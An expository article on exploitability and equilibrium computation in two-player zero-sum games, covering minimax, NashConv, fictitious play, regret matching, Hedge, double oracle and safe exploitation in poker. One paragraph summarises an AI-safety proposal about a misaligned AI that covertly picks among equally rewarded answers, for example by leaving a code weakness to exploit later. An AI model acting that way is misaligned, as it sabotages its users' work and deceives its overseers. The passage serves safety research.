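# Unexploitable search: finding policies with bounded worst-case loss in two-player zero-sum games

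## Exploitability and the worst case in a zero-sum game

In game theory, the exploitability of a strategy is the amount that a player using it loses, compared with optimal play, to an opponent who knows the strategy and responds as well as possible. The measure applies to two-player zero-sum games such as chess, Go and two-handed poker, in which one side wins exactly what the other loses. A player whose strategy has zero exploitability could announce it in advance and still do as well as optimal play guarantees. Most strategies that people or programs use in large games are exploitable to some degree, which researchers try to measure. The idea rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem's simplest case is a game in which both players move once, at the same time.

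### Payoffs, mixed strategies and the value of a game

A two-player zero-sum game can be written as a payoff matrix A. The first player picks a row i and the second picks a column j, each without seeing the other's choice. The second player then pays the first aᵢⱼ, or receives payment from the first if aᵢⱼ is negative. Karlin and Peres (2015) open *Game Theory, Alive* with a game of this kind. Hider puts either one coin in his left hand or two coins in his right, and Chooser names a hand and keeps whatever is in it.

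| | One coin, left hand | Two coins, right hand |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser names left | 1 | 0 |
| Chooser names right | 0 | 2 |

If each player has to settle on a single action, Hider can limit his loss to 1 by always hiding the single coin, but Chooser can guarantee nothing above 0, since either hand may be empty. These two guarantees become equal if the players can randomise. A mixed strategy gives the probability of each action, as a list x for the first player and a list y for the second. The first player's expected payoff is then xᵀAy, the sum of the entries aᵢⱼ, each multiplied by the probability xᵢyⱼ that the players choose that pair of actions. If Chooser names the left hand with probability 2/3, she expects to win 2/3 of a coin whichever hand Hider uses. If Hider uses his left hand with probability 2/3, he expects to lose 2/3 of a coin whichever hand she names. Neither player can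 guarantee a better result, so the value of the game is 2/3.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a number v:

max_x min_y xᵀAy = v = min_y max_x xᵀAy

On the left, the first player reveals her probabilities, but not the action she draws from them, and the second player replies. On the right, the second player reveals his probabilities first. Replying never hurts a player, so the left side is never larger than the right.

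For the other direction, Karlin and Peres use a geometric argument. Suppose there were a gap between the two sides, and let λ be a number inside it. If λ is subtracted from every entry of the matrix, the first player cannot guarantee a positive payoff in the new game, and the second player cannot hold the first to zero or less. Each strategy y of the second player produces a list of payoffs, one for each row. Every such list must contain a positive entry, because otherwise y would hold the first player to zero or less. These lists, together with every list that is at least as large in each position, form a closed convex set that does not contain the all-zero list, so a plane separates the set from zero. The coefficients of that plane cannot be negative. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are a mixed strategy that earns the first player more than zero against every y, which contradicts the assumption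 that there was a gap.

A zero-sum game with infinitely many strategies may have no equilibrium. Karlin and Peres give as an exercise a game in which both players name a positive integer and the player with the lower number pays the other a dollar. The first player cannot guarantee a payoff above −1, the second cannot guarantee a loss below 1, and no equilibrium exists.

### Exploitability

A best response to a given strategy is a strategy that earns the most against it. In a matrix game it is easy to find. Once x is fixed, every column has a definite expected payoff, and the opponent loses nothing by putting all his probability on the column that suits him best. What x guarantees is therefore min_y xᵀAy, the smallest of those column payoffs, and its exploitability is the distance by which this guarantee falls short of the value:

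expl(x) = v − min_y xᵀAy

For the second player the same quantity is expl(y) = max_x xᵀAy − v. Neither player's exploitability can be negative, because v is the best value either can guarantee. A Chooser who names a hand by tossing a fair coin guarantees herself 1/2, so her exploitability is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. The definition also applies to games with many moves if we replace xᵀAy with the expected payoff of the whole game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form for two-player video games.

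In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game's value is 0 because the players' positions are symmetric.

| Probabilities of Rock, Paper, Scissors | Payoff against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

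The player in the middle row plays Rock too often. An opponent who always plays Paper beats Rock half of the time and loses to Scissors a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 1/4 a round. The middle-row player comes out ahead against an opponent who always plays Scissors, but exploitability counts only the worst column. It is measured in the same units as the payoffs, so figures from different games can't be compared without knowing the stakes. The largest possible figure in this game is 1, since nobody can lose more than 1 a round. Poker researchers use chips or big blinds (a standard forced bet) per hand.

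### NashConv and the duality gap

A program usually has to play both sides of a game, so researchers tend to evaluate a pair of strategies. NashConv is the sum of the two exploitabilities:

NashConv(x, y) = expl(x) + expl(y)
 = (v − min_y′ xᵀAy′) + (max_x′ x′ᵀAy − v)
 = max_x′ x′ᵀAy − min_y′ xᵀAy′

The value v cancels, leaving what optimisation theorists call the duality gap. The first term is an upper bound on v given by y, the second is a lower bound given by x, and the gap is the difference between them. The cancellation is useful in practice because the gap can be computed from just two best responses, without knowing v. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that computing v is in general as hard as computing an optimal strategy.

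NashConv, or the duality gap, is zero exactly when the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games* (2025) also uses the fact that the gap is a convex function of the pair, so a descent method cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not an equilibrium.

There is a second way to arrive at the same total. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library of games and learning algorithms, defines NashConv as the sum of what each player would gain by switching to a best response:

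(max_x′ x′ᵀAy − xᵀAy) + (xᵀAy − min_y′ xᵀAy′)

This time the pair's own payoff xᵀAy cancels. The totals agree, but the separate terms may differ. Suppose the first player in rock-paper-scissors uses (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and the second always plays Rock. On average they tie. The first player's exploitability is 1/4 and the second player's is 1. But the first player could gain 1 by switching to Paper, while the second could gain only 1/4 by switching. The figures are swapped because what a player can gain by switching depends on the other player's weakness. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) labels each player's gain from switching as that player's "exploitability", which would make the player who always plays Rock look like the safer of the two.

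Papers define exploitability differently, so a reader has to check the definitions before comparing numbers. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, define it for one player, as the shortfall from the value. Abe and Kaneko (2021), in *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, define it as the sum of both players' shortfalls, as does *ApproxED* (2023). OpenSpiel divides the sum by the number of players, as do Timbers and colleagues. For the pair just described, these conventions give 1/4 and 1 for the two players, 5/4 for the sum and 5/8 for half of it. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) takes the larger of the two gains from switching, here 1, and calls it the Nash gap.

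A similar factor of two affects approximate equilibria. A pair of strategies is usually called an ε-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by changing alone. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) shows that any pair with NashConv at most ε meets this definition, because the two gains are non-negative and add up to at most ε. However, *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) notes that an ε-equilibrium only guarantees a NashConv of at most 2ε, and one player's strategy may account for all of it. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses a stricter definition that applies the threshold ε to the sum of the gains.

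### Why the guarantee needs two players and zero sums

Karlin and Peres show that a pair of strategies in a two-player zero-sum game is an equilibrium exactly when each strategy is optimal on its own, meaning that it guarantees its player the value v. Equilibrium strategies are therefore interchangeable. If one player takes a strategy from one equilibrium and the opponent takes a strategy from another, the two strategies also form an equilibrium with payoff v, so the players do not need to agree on which equilibrium to play.

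An equilibrium strategy is therefore useful on its own, because it earns at least v on average against any opponent, even one who has read it in advance. Since expl(x) doesn't depend on the actual opponent, a programmer can reduce it without modeling that opponent.

The two players' payoffs can sum to any constant, not just zero. If chess is scored as 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss, the players' scores always add up to 1, and subtracting 1/2 from each score makes the game zero-sum.

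Both properties can fail with other payoffs. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each steers left or right. Each gets 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. Both steering left is an equilibrium, and so is both steering right, but if one driver follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, they crash. Steering left therefore guarantees a driver only 0, although each driver gets 1 in the equilibrium. The properties can also fail in a zero-sum game with three players. Adding a bystander who makes no decisions and loses whatever the drivers win makes the payoffs sum to zero, but the drivers' problem is unchanged. *ApproxED* defines NashConv for any number of players as the sum of their gains from switching. A total of zero still identifies an equilibrium, but a low total no longer guarantees any single player a minimum payoff. Learning is also harder.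 According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the Nash-Q algorithm converges in games with general payoffs only under special conditions, such as when every one-shot game encountered during learning has an outcome that gives all players their highest payoff.

### What exploitability leaves out

Exploitability measures how bad the worst case is, but not how hard it is for an opponent to find. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play. It is as exploitable as a program that resigns every game, because a perfect opponent always beats both.

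*Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength* (Davis, Burch and Bowling, 2014) gives evidence that this also happens in practice. In a 2009 experiment, Waugh played a pool of strategies against one another in Leduc Hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. The correlation between a strategy's exploitability and its rank was only 0.15 when average winnings decided the ranking, and 0.30 when the weakest strategy was eliminated each round. In the limit Texas Hold'em event of the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the winner under the elimination ranking was more exploitable than three of the strategies it defeated. The two orderings can differ only to a limited extent, because a player with exploitability ε can fall at most ε per game below the game's value against any opponent. Results like these therefore require fairly exploitable strategies.

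Match results can also understate how much a policy can lose. Timbers and colleagues trained a program for Leduc poker with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, and matched it against a strategy from CFR+, an algorithm that approaches equilibrium. The A2C program lost 0.72 a game. Its NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player who acts at random. Half of its NashConv, 2.39, is what a best response would have won per game on average across the two seats, so the program's loss in the match was less than a third of its loss to a best response.

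Low exploitability is also a poor guide to how much a player wins from weak opponents. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors uniformly at random earns 0 on average against an opponent who always plays Rock, while always playing Paper would earn 1 a round. Caen and colleagues measured a similar difference in Leduc Hold'em. Against an opponent who raised far too often and had an exploitability of 1.26 big blinds a hand, an equilibrium strategy won 0.018 big blinds a hand, while their own program, which adapts to the opponent it observes, won 0.839.

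The equilibrium strategy did poorly partly because Caen and colleagues made its opponents by taking an equilibrium strategy and shifting probability among the actions it already mixes. Every action that an equilibrium strategy uses earns the same against the other side's equilibrium strategy, so these shifts should not reduce the opponent's expected winnings, and the result of 0.018 is close enough to zero to be consistent with this. An opponent who chooses actions that no equilibrium uses can lose to an equilibrium player who isn't trying to exploit anyone. Adapting can also do worse than equilibrium play. The adaptive program gained 0.106 a hand more than equilibrium play on average across the twelve test opponents, but did 0.171 worse against one who called slightly too often.

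### Two uses of "unexploitable search"

In its plain sense, unexploitable search is any search, before or during play, for a strategy with bounded exploitability. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022) pursues this aim in two-player Atari games. The rules and payoffs are given, and the task is to get close to equilibrium. This is a straightforward computation for a small matrix game, but much harder in two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, which has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points by Timbers and colleagues' count.

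Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute gave the phrase a second meaning in *Unexploitable search* (2025). They consider an AI that works on tasks such as coding or research advice, where many different answers earn about the same reward. A misaligned AI could pick among those answers to serve some other aim, for instance by leaving a weakness in the code to use later. Pfau and Irving propose training the AI in a zero-sum game where, at equilibrium, it chooses at random among the equally good answers. The designer chooses the game's payoffs to produce this behaviour. Since training reaches equilibria only approximately, they ask for a game whose approximate equilibria also prevent the misuse.

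## Computing low-exploitability strategies in matrix games

When a payoff matrix is small enough to write down, a computer can find a strategy with zero exploitability by linear programming. Larger games call for methods that approach equilibrium over many rounds. A game with two actions on each side is enough to show how most of these methods behave:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −1 |
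| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

If the first player picks row 1 with probability p, she earns 3p − 1 on average against column 1 and 1 − 2p against column 2. Her guarantee is the smaller of these figures. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the guarantee is largest where they are equal, at p = 0.4, and the value of the game is 0.2. Uniform play (p = 0.5) earns 0.5 against column 1 but 0 against column 2, so its exploitability is 0.2. The matrix is symmetric, so the second player's optimal probability q for column 1 is also 0.4. Uniform play by the second player has exploitability 0.3, because row 1 earns 0.5 against it.

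### Linear programming

With more actions the crossing point is harder to find, but the problem keeps the same form. The first player wants the largest number z that none of the column payoffs falls below:

maximise z
subject to Σᵢ xᵢaᵢⱼ ≥ z for every column j, Σᵢ xᵢ = 1, and xᵢ ≥ 0

In the example, the constraints are 3p − 1 ≥ z and 1 − 2p ≥ z. The objective and constraints are linear in x and z, so this is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve in time polynomial in the size of the matrix. The second player's problem, minimising the largest row payoff, is the dual of this program. A linear program and its dual have the same optimal value, which gives another proof of the minimax theorem. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025) note in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* that solving matrix games is equivalent to linear programming in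 general.

A solver needs the whole matrix at once, and *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) notes that this often becomes computationally impractical in large games. Iterative methods need much less in each round, usually only the payoff of each action against the opponent's current strategy, or a single best response. However, they leave some exploitability, which shrinks with more rounds.

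### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play around 1950. In every round, each player chooses a best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions, and the algorithm outputs these frequencies. Suppose both players in the example start with their first action and then update at the same time.

| After round | Row played | Column played | Frequency of row 1 | Frequency of column 1 | NashConv of the frequencies |
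|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

In round 2 the first player has seen only column 1, so she repeats row 1, while the second player has seen only row 1 and switches to column 2. Row 2 becomes better for her when the frequency of column 1 drops below 0.4, which happens after round 3. He returns to column 1 in round 9, once the frequency of row 1 has dropped below 0.4. After 15 rounds her frequencies are exactly optimal, but by then he has played column 1 too often, so row 1 is still her best response and she overshoots again.

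Julia Robinson proved in 1951, by induction on the size of the matrix, that the frequencies nevertheless converge to equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game. If every row and column is a best response at some point during a stretch of rounds, each action's running total was level with the best one at that point, so the totals cannot be far apart by the end of the stretch. If some action is never a best response during the stretch, nobody plays it, so the players are in effect playing a smaller matrix, and the induction hypothesis applies. For an m-by-n matrix, the argument gives a NashConv of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) after t rounds. This is t^(−1/2) in the example, but only t^(−1/18) when each player has ten actions.

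Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/2) in every game. Daskalakis and Pan gave the first counterexample in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). They obtained a rate of t^(−1/n) on the n-by-n identity matrix, but only by breaking ties between best responses in whatever way slowed convergence most. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) showed that the conjectured rate holds on the same matrices when each player breaks ties by a fixed order, which suggested that the conjecture failed only because of how ties were broken. Wang's *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) disproved this with a 10-by-10 game in which no ties occur after the first round and the rate is t^(−1/3).

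*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, November 2026) refutes the conjecture more thoroughly by showing that no single power of t bounds fictitious play's convergence in all games. For every integer k ≥ 2, it constructs a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player and a rate of t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first move. The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and enlarges the game one step at a time. In each enlarged game, play follows the smaller game for a long segment, and the added actions then restore the relative scores so that a similar segment can begin. The construction was also checked in the proof assistant Lean. At k = 8, where each player has 76 actions, cutting NashConv by a factor of ten eventually takes about 10⁸ times as many rounds. It remains open whether a game with n actions can be as slow as roughly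 t^(−1/n) without ties, and which games keep Karlin's rate. Generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors keep it if both players start alike and break ties by the same rule.

The method is slow partly because it gives each new best response a fixed weight, 1/(t+1). Markakis and Santorinaios instead choose the weight in each round that minimises NashConv. When several best responses tie, that weight may be zero and the method can stall, so they require a small minimum weight. They prove a convergence rate of 1/T after T rounds, with a constant that depends on the game.

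### Regret and the average strategy

Fictitious play converges when both players use it, but it is a poor way to play against anyone else. An opponent who knows the rule can predict every action. A player's regret measures this kind of failure. It is how much more she would have earned over the past rounds by always playing the best single fixed strategy. If the players use strategies xₜ and yₜ in round t, their regrets after T rounds are

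R₁ = max_x Σₜ xᵀAyₜ − Σₜ xₜᵀAyₜ
R₂ = Σₜ xₜᵀAyₜ − min_y Σₜ xₜᵀAy

The payoffs that the players actually received cancel when the two regrets are added. Write x̄ and ȳ for the average strategies. Since payoffs are linear, Σₜ xᵀAyₜ equals T·xᵀAȳ, and likewise for the other sum, so

(R₁ + R₂)/T = max_x xᵀAȳ − min_y x̄ᵀAy = NashConv(x̄, ȳ)

The 15 rounds of fictitious play above confirm this. The first player won 7 in total and would have won 9 by always playing row 1, so R₁ = 2. The second player lost 7 and would have lost only 3 by playing either column throughout, so R₂ = 4. The regrets sum to 6, and dividing by 15 gives the NashConv of 0.4 in the table. However, the players' individual regrets do not match the exploitabilities of their average strategies. The first player's average strategy has zero exploitability although her regret is 2, and the second player's has exploitability 0.4.

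If both players use learning rules whose regrets grow more slowly than T, their average strategies therefore approach equilibrium, and neither player needs to know the other's rule.

### Hedge and regret matching

Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, shifts probability gradually toward better actions instead of switching abruptly to a best response as fictitious play does. Let Gₜ(i) be the total payoff that action i would have earned in the first t rounds. Hedge then plays action i with probability proportional to exp(ηGₜ(i)), where η is a step size. In the example with η = 1, both players start by playing each action with probability 0.5. Row 1 would have earned 0.5 and row 2 nothing, so p rises to 0.62, while q falls to 0.38 because column 1 was worse for the column player. Against this new q, row 2 earns more, so p falls back to 0.60.

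The regret bound comes from tracking a smoothed version of the best total:

Φₜ = (1/η) log[(1/m) Σᵢ exp(ηGₜ(i))]

This quantity is at most (log m)/η below the best action's total. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, it rises each round by at most Hedge's payoff plus η/2. Adding up the rounds gives R₁ ≤ (log m)/η + ηT/2, and the best choice of η makes the bound √(2T log m). If both players use Hedge, the NashConv of their average strategies is at most (√(2 log m) + √(2 log n))/√T. With two actions each, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 55,000 rounds.

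Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, has no step size to choose. A player keeps a running regret for each action, and after every round adds to it what the action would have earned minus what her strategy earned. She then plays each action that has positive regret with probability proportional to that regret, and gives the other actions probability zero. If no regret is positive, she may play any strategy.

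In the example, both players again start uniformly. The first player's strategy earns 0.25, so her regrets become 0.25 for row 1 and −0.25 for row 2, and she plays row 1 next. The second player's regrets become −0.25 for column 1 and 0.25 for column 2, so he plays column 2. After that round, her regrets are 0.25 and 1.75, so she plays row 1 with probability 1/8. His regrets are −3.25 and 0.25, so he keeps playing column 2, although column 1 is now better against her strategy.

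A variant called regret matching⁺ avoids this delay by setting every negative regret to zero after each round. His regret for column 1 then starts from 0 instead of −3.25, and one more round moves most of his probability there. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the only difference between the two rules, and it makes convergence much faster in practice.

The regret bound for regret matching has a geometric proof. The algorithm plays each action with probability proportional to the positive part of its cumulative regret. Each round's regrets, weighted by these probabilities, sum to zero, so the vector of new regrets is orthogonal to the positive part of the cumulative regret vector. The squared length of that positive part therefore grows by at most a constant per round, and its length, which bounds the player's regret, is at most of order √T after T rounds. This bound also grows with the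 square root of the number of actions, while Hedge's grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Programs for large games still tend to use regret matching because rescaling the payoffs does not change its behaviour. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard method for poker, runs it at every decision point.

### Why simple gradient play cycles

All of these guarantees concern the average strategy. The strategy in the latest round can behave very differently. Let u = p − 0.4 and w = q − 0.4 be the players' distances from equilibrium in the example. The expected payoff is then 0.2 + 5uw. If each player takes a step of size η in the direction that improves their own payoff, the updates are

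u ← u + 5ηw
w ← w − 5ηu

Squaring and adding shows that u² + w² grows by a factor of 1 + 25η² in every round. With η = 0.04, the pair moves about 2 percent further from equilibrium each round, spiraling outward until it reaches the edge of the allowed range. With infinitely small steps it would circle forever, and the average over each full circle would be the equilibrium. *ApproxED* describes the cause in the simpler game with payoff xy, where the best direction for one player reverses whenever the other player's strategy crosses the equilibrium, so the first player has to learn the response again.

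Hedge has the same problem. According to *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, its latest strategies move towards the boundary, where players put almost all their probability on some of their actions.

### Optimistic updates

An optimistic player assumes that the next round will resemble the last one and counts the latest payoffs twice. In gradient play, she replaces w with 2w minus its previous value to predict the opponent's next strategy. In the example with η = 0.04, the distance to equilibrium now shrinks by about 2 percent a round after the first few steps. The related extragradient method takes a trial step, evaluates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to step from the original point.

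Optimism also improves the average strategy, as Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, shows with precise constants. For payoffs between −1 and 1 and η = 1/2, the first player's regret satisfies

R₁ ≤ 2 log m + ½ Σₜ ‖gₜ − gₜ₋₁‖² − ½ Σₜ ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖²

where gₜ = Ayₜ lists her payoffs in round t. (The norms measure the largest change in a payoff and the total change in the probabilities.) The first sum is the cost of wrong predictions. Her payoffs change only because the opponent's strategy changes, and by no more than that strategy does. The opponent's own regret bound contains a matching negative term for those changes. When the two bounds are added, the negative terms absorb the cost of the wrong predictions, leaving

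R₁ + R₂ ≤ 2 log m + 2 log n + 1

This total does not grow with T, so NashConv falls as 1/T. With two actions each, the bound reaches 0.01 after about 380 rounds instead of 55,000. The improvement depends on both players using the method, since payoffs against an arbitrary opponent need not be predictable. Tsuchiya also proves a lower bound that matches the leading term 2 log m + 2 log n exactly, so a sharper analysis of this version cannot reduce that term.

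Rules that change strategy abruptly can achieve similar gains, but these are harder to prove. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) show in *Optimism Without Regularization* that optimistic fictitious play has constant total regret in every two-by-two game whose only equilibrium has both players mixing their two actions, such as the running example. Their experiments on 15-by-15 games showed the same pattern. Letting the players move in turn, another common modification, does not help fictitious play in the same way. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the regret of the alternating version in matching pennies still grows at least as fast as √T.

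Optimistic regret matching can converge as slowly as 1/√T in a 3-by-3 game. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the length of the regret vector, which acts as the inverse of a step size. When the length shrinks, the player's strategy swings widely and the opponent's predictions fail. Their version, IREG-PRM⁺, never lets the length decrease and converges at a rate of 1/T with no parameters to tune.

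### Making the latest strategy converge

A program that outputs its average strategy must store that average alongside its current strategy, which takes a lot of memory in a large game. Outputting the latest strategy would be simpler, but this does not work in general for regret matching⁺ or its optimistic version, because their latest strategies fail to converge in some 3-by-3 games.

When the equilibrium is unique, the latest strategy of Optimistic Hedge converges to it linearly, meaning that the distance to equilibrium eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round. However, this factor can be extremely close to 1. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* shows that the progress per round falls exponentially in 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. When δ is small, the algorithm passes close to the boundary of the strategy space, where it moves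 towards equilibrium very slowly. Therefore, no bound on the latest strategy can hold for all games of a given size.

Regularisation penalises each player for moving away from a reference strategy. Suppose the penalty in the example is τ/2 times the squared distance between each player's probability and 0.5. This turns the circles of gradient play into inward spirals, provided the steps are small enough. But the spirals converge to the equilibrium of the penalised game rather than that of the original game. For τ = 1 this is p ≈ 0.423 and q ≈ 0.385, with a NashConv of 0.077 in the original game. For τ = 0.1 the NashConv falls to 0.008, but the steps must be about ten times smaller. Algorithms avoid this trade-off by reducing the penalty over time, or by moving the reference strategy to the latest solution and solving again.

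Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, prove that the latest strategies of IREG-PRM⁺ converge to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game without a penalty. The length of the regret vector rises to a finite limit, so the step size also approaches a limit. Near a unique equilibrium, convergence is linear if the limiting step size is small enough. They tested 216 random games, and the condition held in all 184 for which they could determine the limit numerically.

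*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) instead has each player play the running average of the strategies produced by an internal learning algorithm. The algorithm needs the payoff each action would have earned against the opponent's latest internal strategy, which the opponent didn't play. Because payoffs are linear, a player can recover these payoffs in round t by multiplying the observed payoffs by t and subtracting t − 1 times the previous round's observed payoffs. The latest strategy played then has whatever guarantee the average had.

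These results assume that players see the payoff every action would have given. If they see only the payoff of the action they took, and each learns independently, the exploitability of the latest strategy can't fall faster than t^(−1/4). *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) attains that rate, up to logarithmic factors, by using a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero.

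### Double oracle

Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, is useful when a matrix has too many rows and columns to list but a player can still compute a best response to a given strategy. It starts with a few actions for each player and solves that small game exactly, usually by linear programming. It then finds each player's best response in the full game to the opponent's equilibrium strategy and adds both responses to the small game. When neither response improves on the small game's equilibrium, that equilibrium also solves the full game. The two best responses give the exact NashConv at every stage, so the algorithm can also stop early at a chosen accuracy.

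The process must end, because each iteration adds at least one new action and there are finitely many. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) report in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that in practice tens or hundreds of iterations often suffice, even in enormous games. Their worst case is a game in which both players name a number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one, and equal numbers tie. The only equilibrium is for both to name n − 1. But the best response to a set of low numbers is at most one above the highest of them, so the highest number double oracle has added rises by at most one per iteration. From a random start, the average number of iterations is proportional to n.

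When n = 2ᵏ, the players can instead name the number one binary digit at a time. This gives a sequential game whose description grows linearly with k. The number of iterations is then exponential in the size of the description, even though the equilibrium uses a single action.

A set of actions may be enough for one player's equilibrium strategy but still be a poor model of that player. *Understanding Optimal Portfolios of Strategies for Solving Two-player Zero-sum Games* (Drabent, Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) gives a 3-by-3 game in which the second player's only equilibrium strategy is column 3. Every row earns 1/2 against that column, so a first player who prepares for column 3 alone may choose row 3. Row 3 earns nothing against the other columns, so its exploitability is 1/2. Double oracle can stop with such a set. Finding the best set of a given size is NP-hard, so an efficient general method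 is unlikely to exist.

### Spending an exploitability budget

A player who expects a particular mistake from the opponent may accept some exploitability in order to profit from it. If ŷ is the predicted strategy and ε is the most she is willing to risk, the problem is

maximise xᵀAŷ subject to expl(x) ≤ ε

The constraint requires every column payoff to be at least v − ε, so this is again a linear program. In the running example, suppose the opponent is predicted to always play column 1. The first player raises p until her payoff against column 2 falls to v − ε, which gives p = 0.4 + ε/2.

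| Budget ε | Probability of row 1 | Payoff if the opponent plays column 1 | Payoff if the opponent plays column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

A budget of 0.2 raises her payoff from 0.2 to 0.5 if the prediction is right and lowers it to 0 if the opponent always plays column 2. The deviation raises her average payoff whenever he plays column 1 more often than his equilibrium frequency of 40 percent. The budget applies to each round, so an opponent who notices the deviation can lower her expected payoff by 0.2 per round until she changes her strategy.

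Restricted Nash responses, which Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007, are another way to make the same trade-off. The player solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the predicted strategy with probability π and is otherwise free to choose the reply that is worst for the player. This is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the payoff against the prediction and the guaranteed payoff, so π determines how much weight exploitability gets instead of setting a limit on it. In the example, the player stays at p = 0.4 for any π below 0.4 and switches to p = 1 for any π above it. Because every unit of exploitability brings the same gain here, choosing π cannot single out a point in between, as a limit on exploitability can. In larger games, the first deviations usually bring more gain per unit of exploitability than later ones. Against one opponent in Leduc Hold'em, a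 response with π = 0.5 achieved 46 percent of the gain from a full best response with only 6 percent of its exploitability.

Earlier methods for safe opponent exploitation built the safety guarantee into how a program constructs its response. McCracken and Bowling (2004) bounded the loss relative to equilibrium, and Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) let a player risk what it had already gained from the opponent's mistakes. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, instead check the finished strategy. Their program records how often the opponent takes each action in broadly similar situations, and counts a deviation only when a confidence interval clearly excludes the equilibrium frequency. It builds a cautious model from those deviations, computes a restricted response, and measures that response's exploitability by computing an exact best response to it. If the exploitability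 exceeds the budget, the program discards the response and tries a smaller π.

A wrong model can therefore reduce the gain but cannot raise the expected loss per hand above the budget. Across 24 scripted opponents in Leduc, the program's eventual gain was 6.2 times that of a method that waits for strong evidence and then switches completely. A method that used the same opponent model but chose at random between the equilibrium strategy and a full best response exceeded the budget by a factor of 13.6. The certificate requires computing an exact best response, which limits the method to fairly small games. In a larger version of Leduc, short matches often ended before the program had enough evidence to deviate.

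Neural networks that learn to exploit opponents usually offer no such guarantee. The program of Caen and colleagues deviates more from equilibrium when training against more exploitable opponents, but nothing limits its own exploitability. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a program that won about 1.0 big blinds a hand in Leduc from a pool of weak opponents, twice as much as a baseline that could not see earlier hands. They judged its safety by its results against equilibrium players, which is weak evidence about the worst case because an equilibrium opponent does not try to punish mistakes. In the running example, every strategy, including always playing row 1, earns 0.2 against the equilibrium mix of columns, yet always playing row 1 has an exploitability of 1.2.

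## Sequential games with hidden information

In poker, players act in turn and see only part of what has happened. Game theorists describe such a game as a tree, also called its extensive form. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each endpoint has a payoff. At some positions, a random event such as a card deal determines the next branch, with probabilities that everyone knows.

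Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is a standard small example. The deck is a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts 1 in the pot and receives one card. The first player checks or bets 1. If she bets, the second player either folds and gives up the pot or calls by adding 1, and the higher card then wins. If she checks, he either checks too, in which case the higher card wins, or bets 1, in which case she folds or calls. There are six equally likely deals, each with four decision positions and five endings, so the tree has 24 decision positions and 30 endings.

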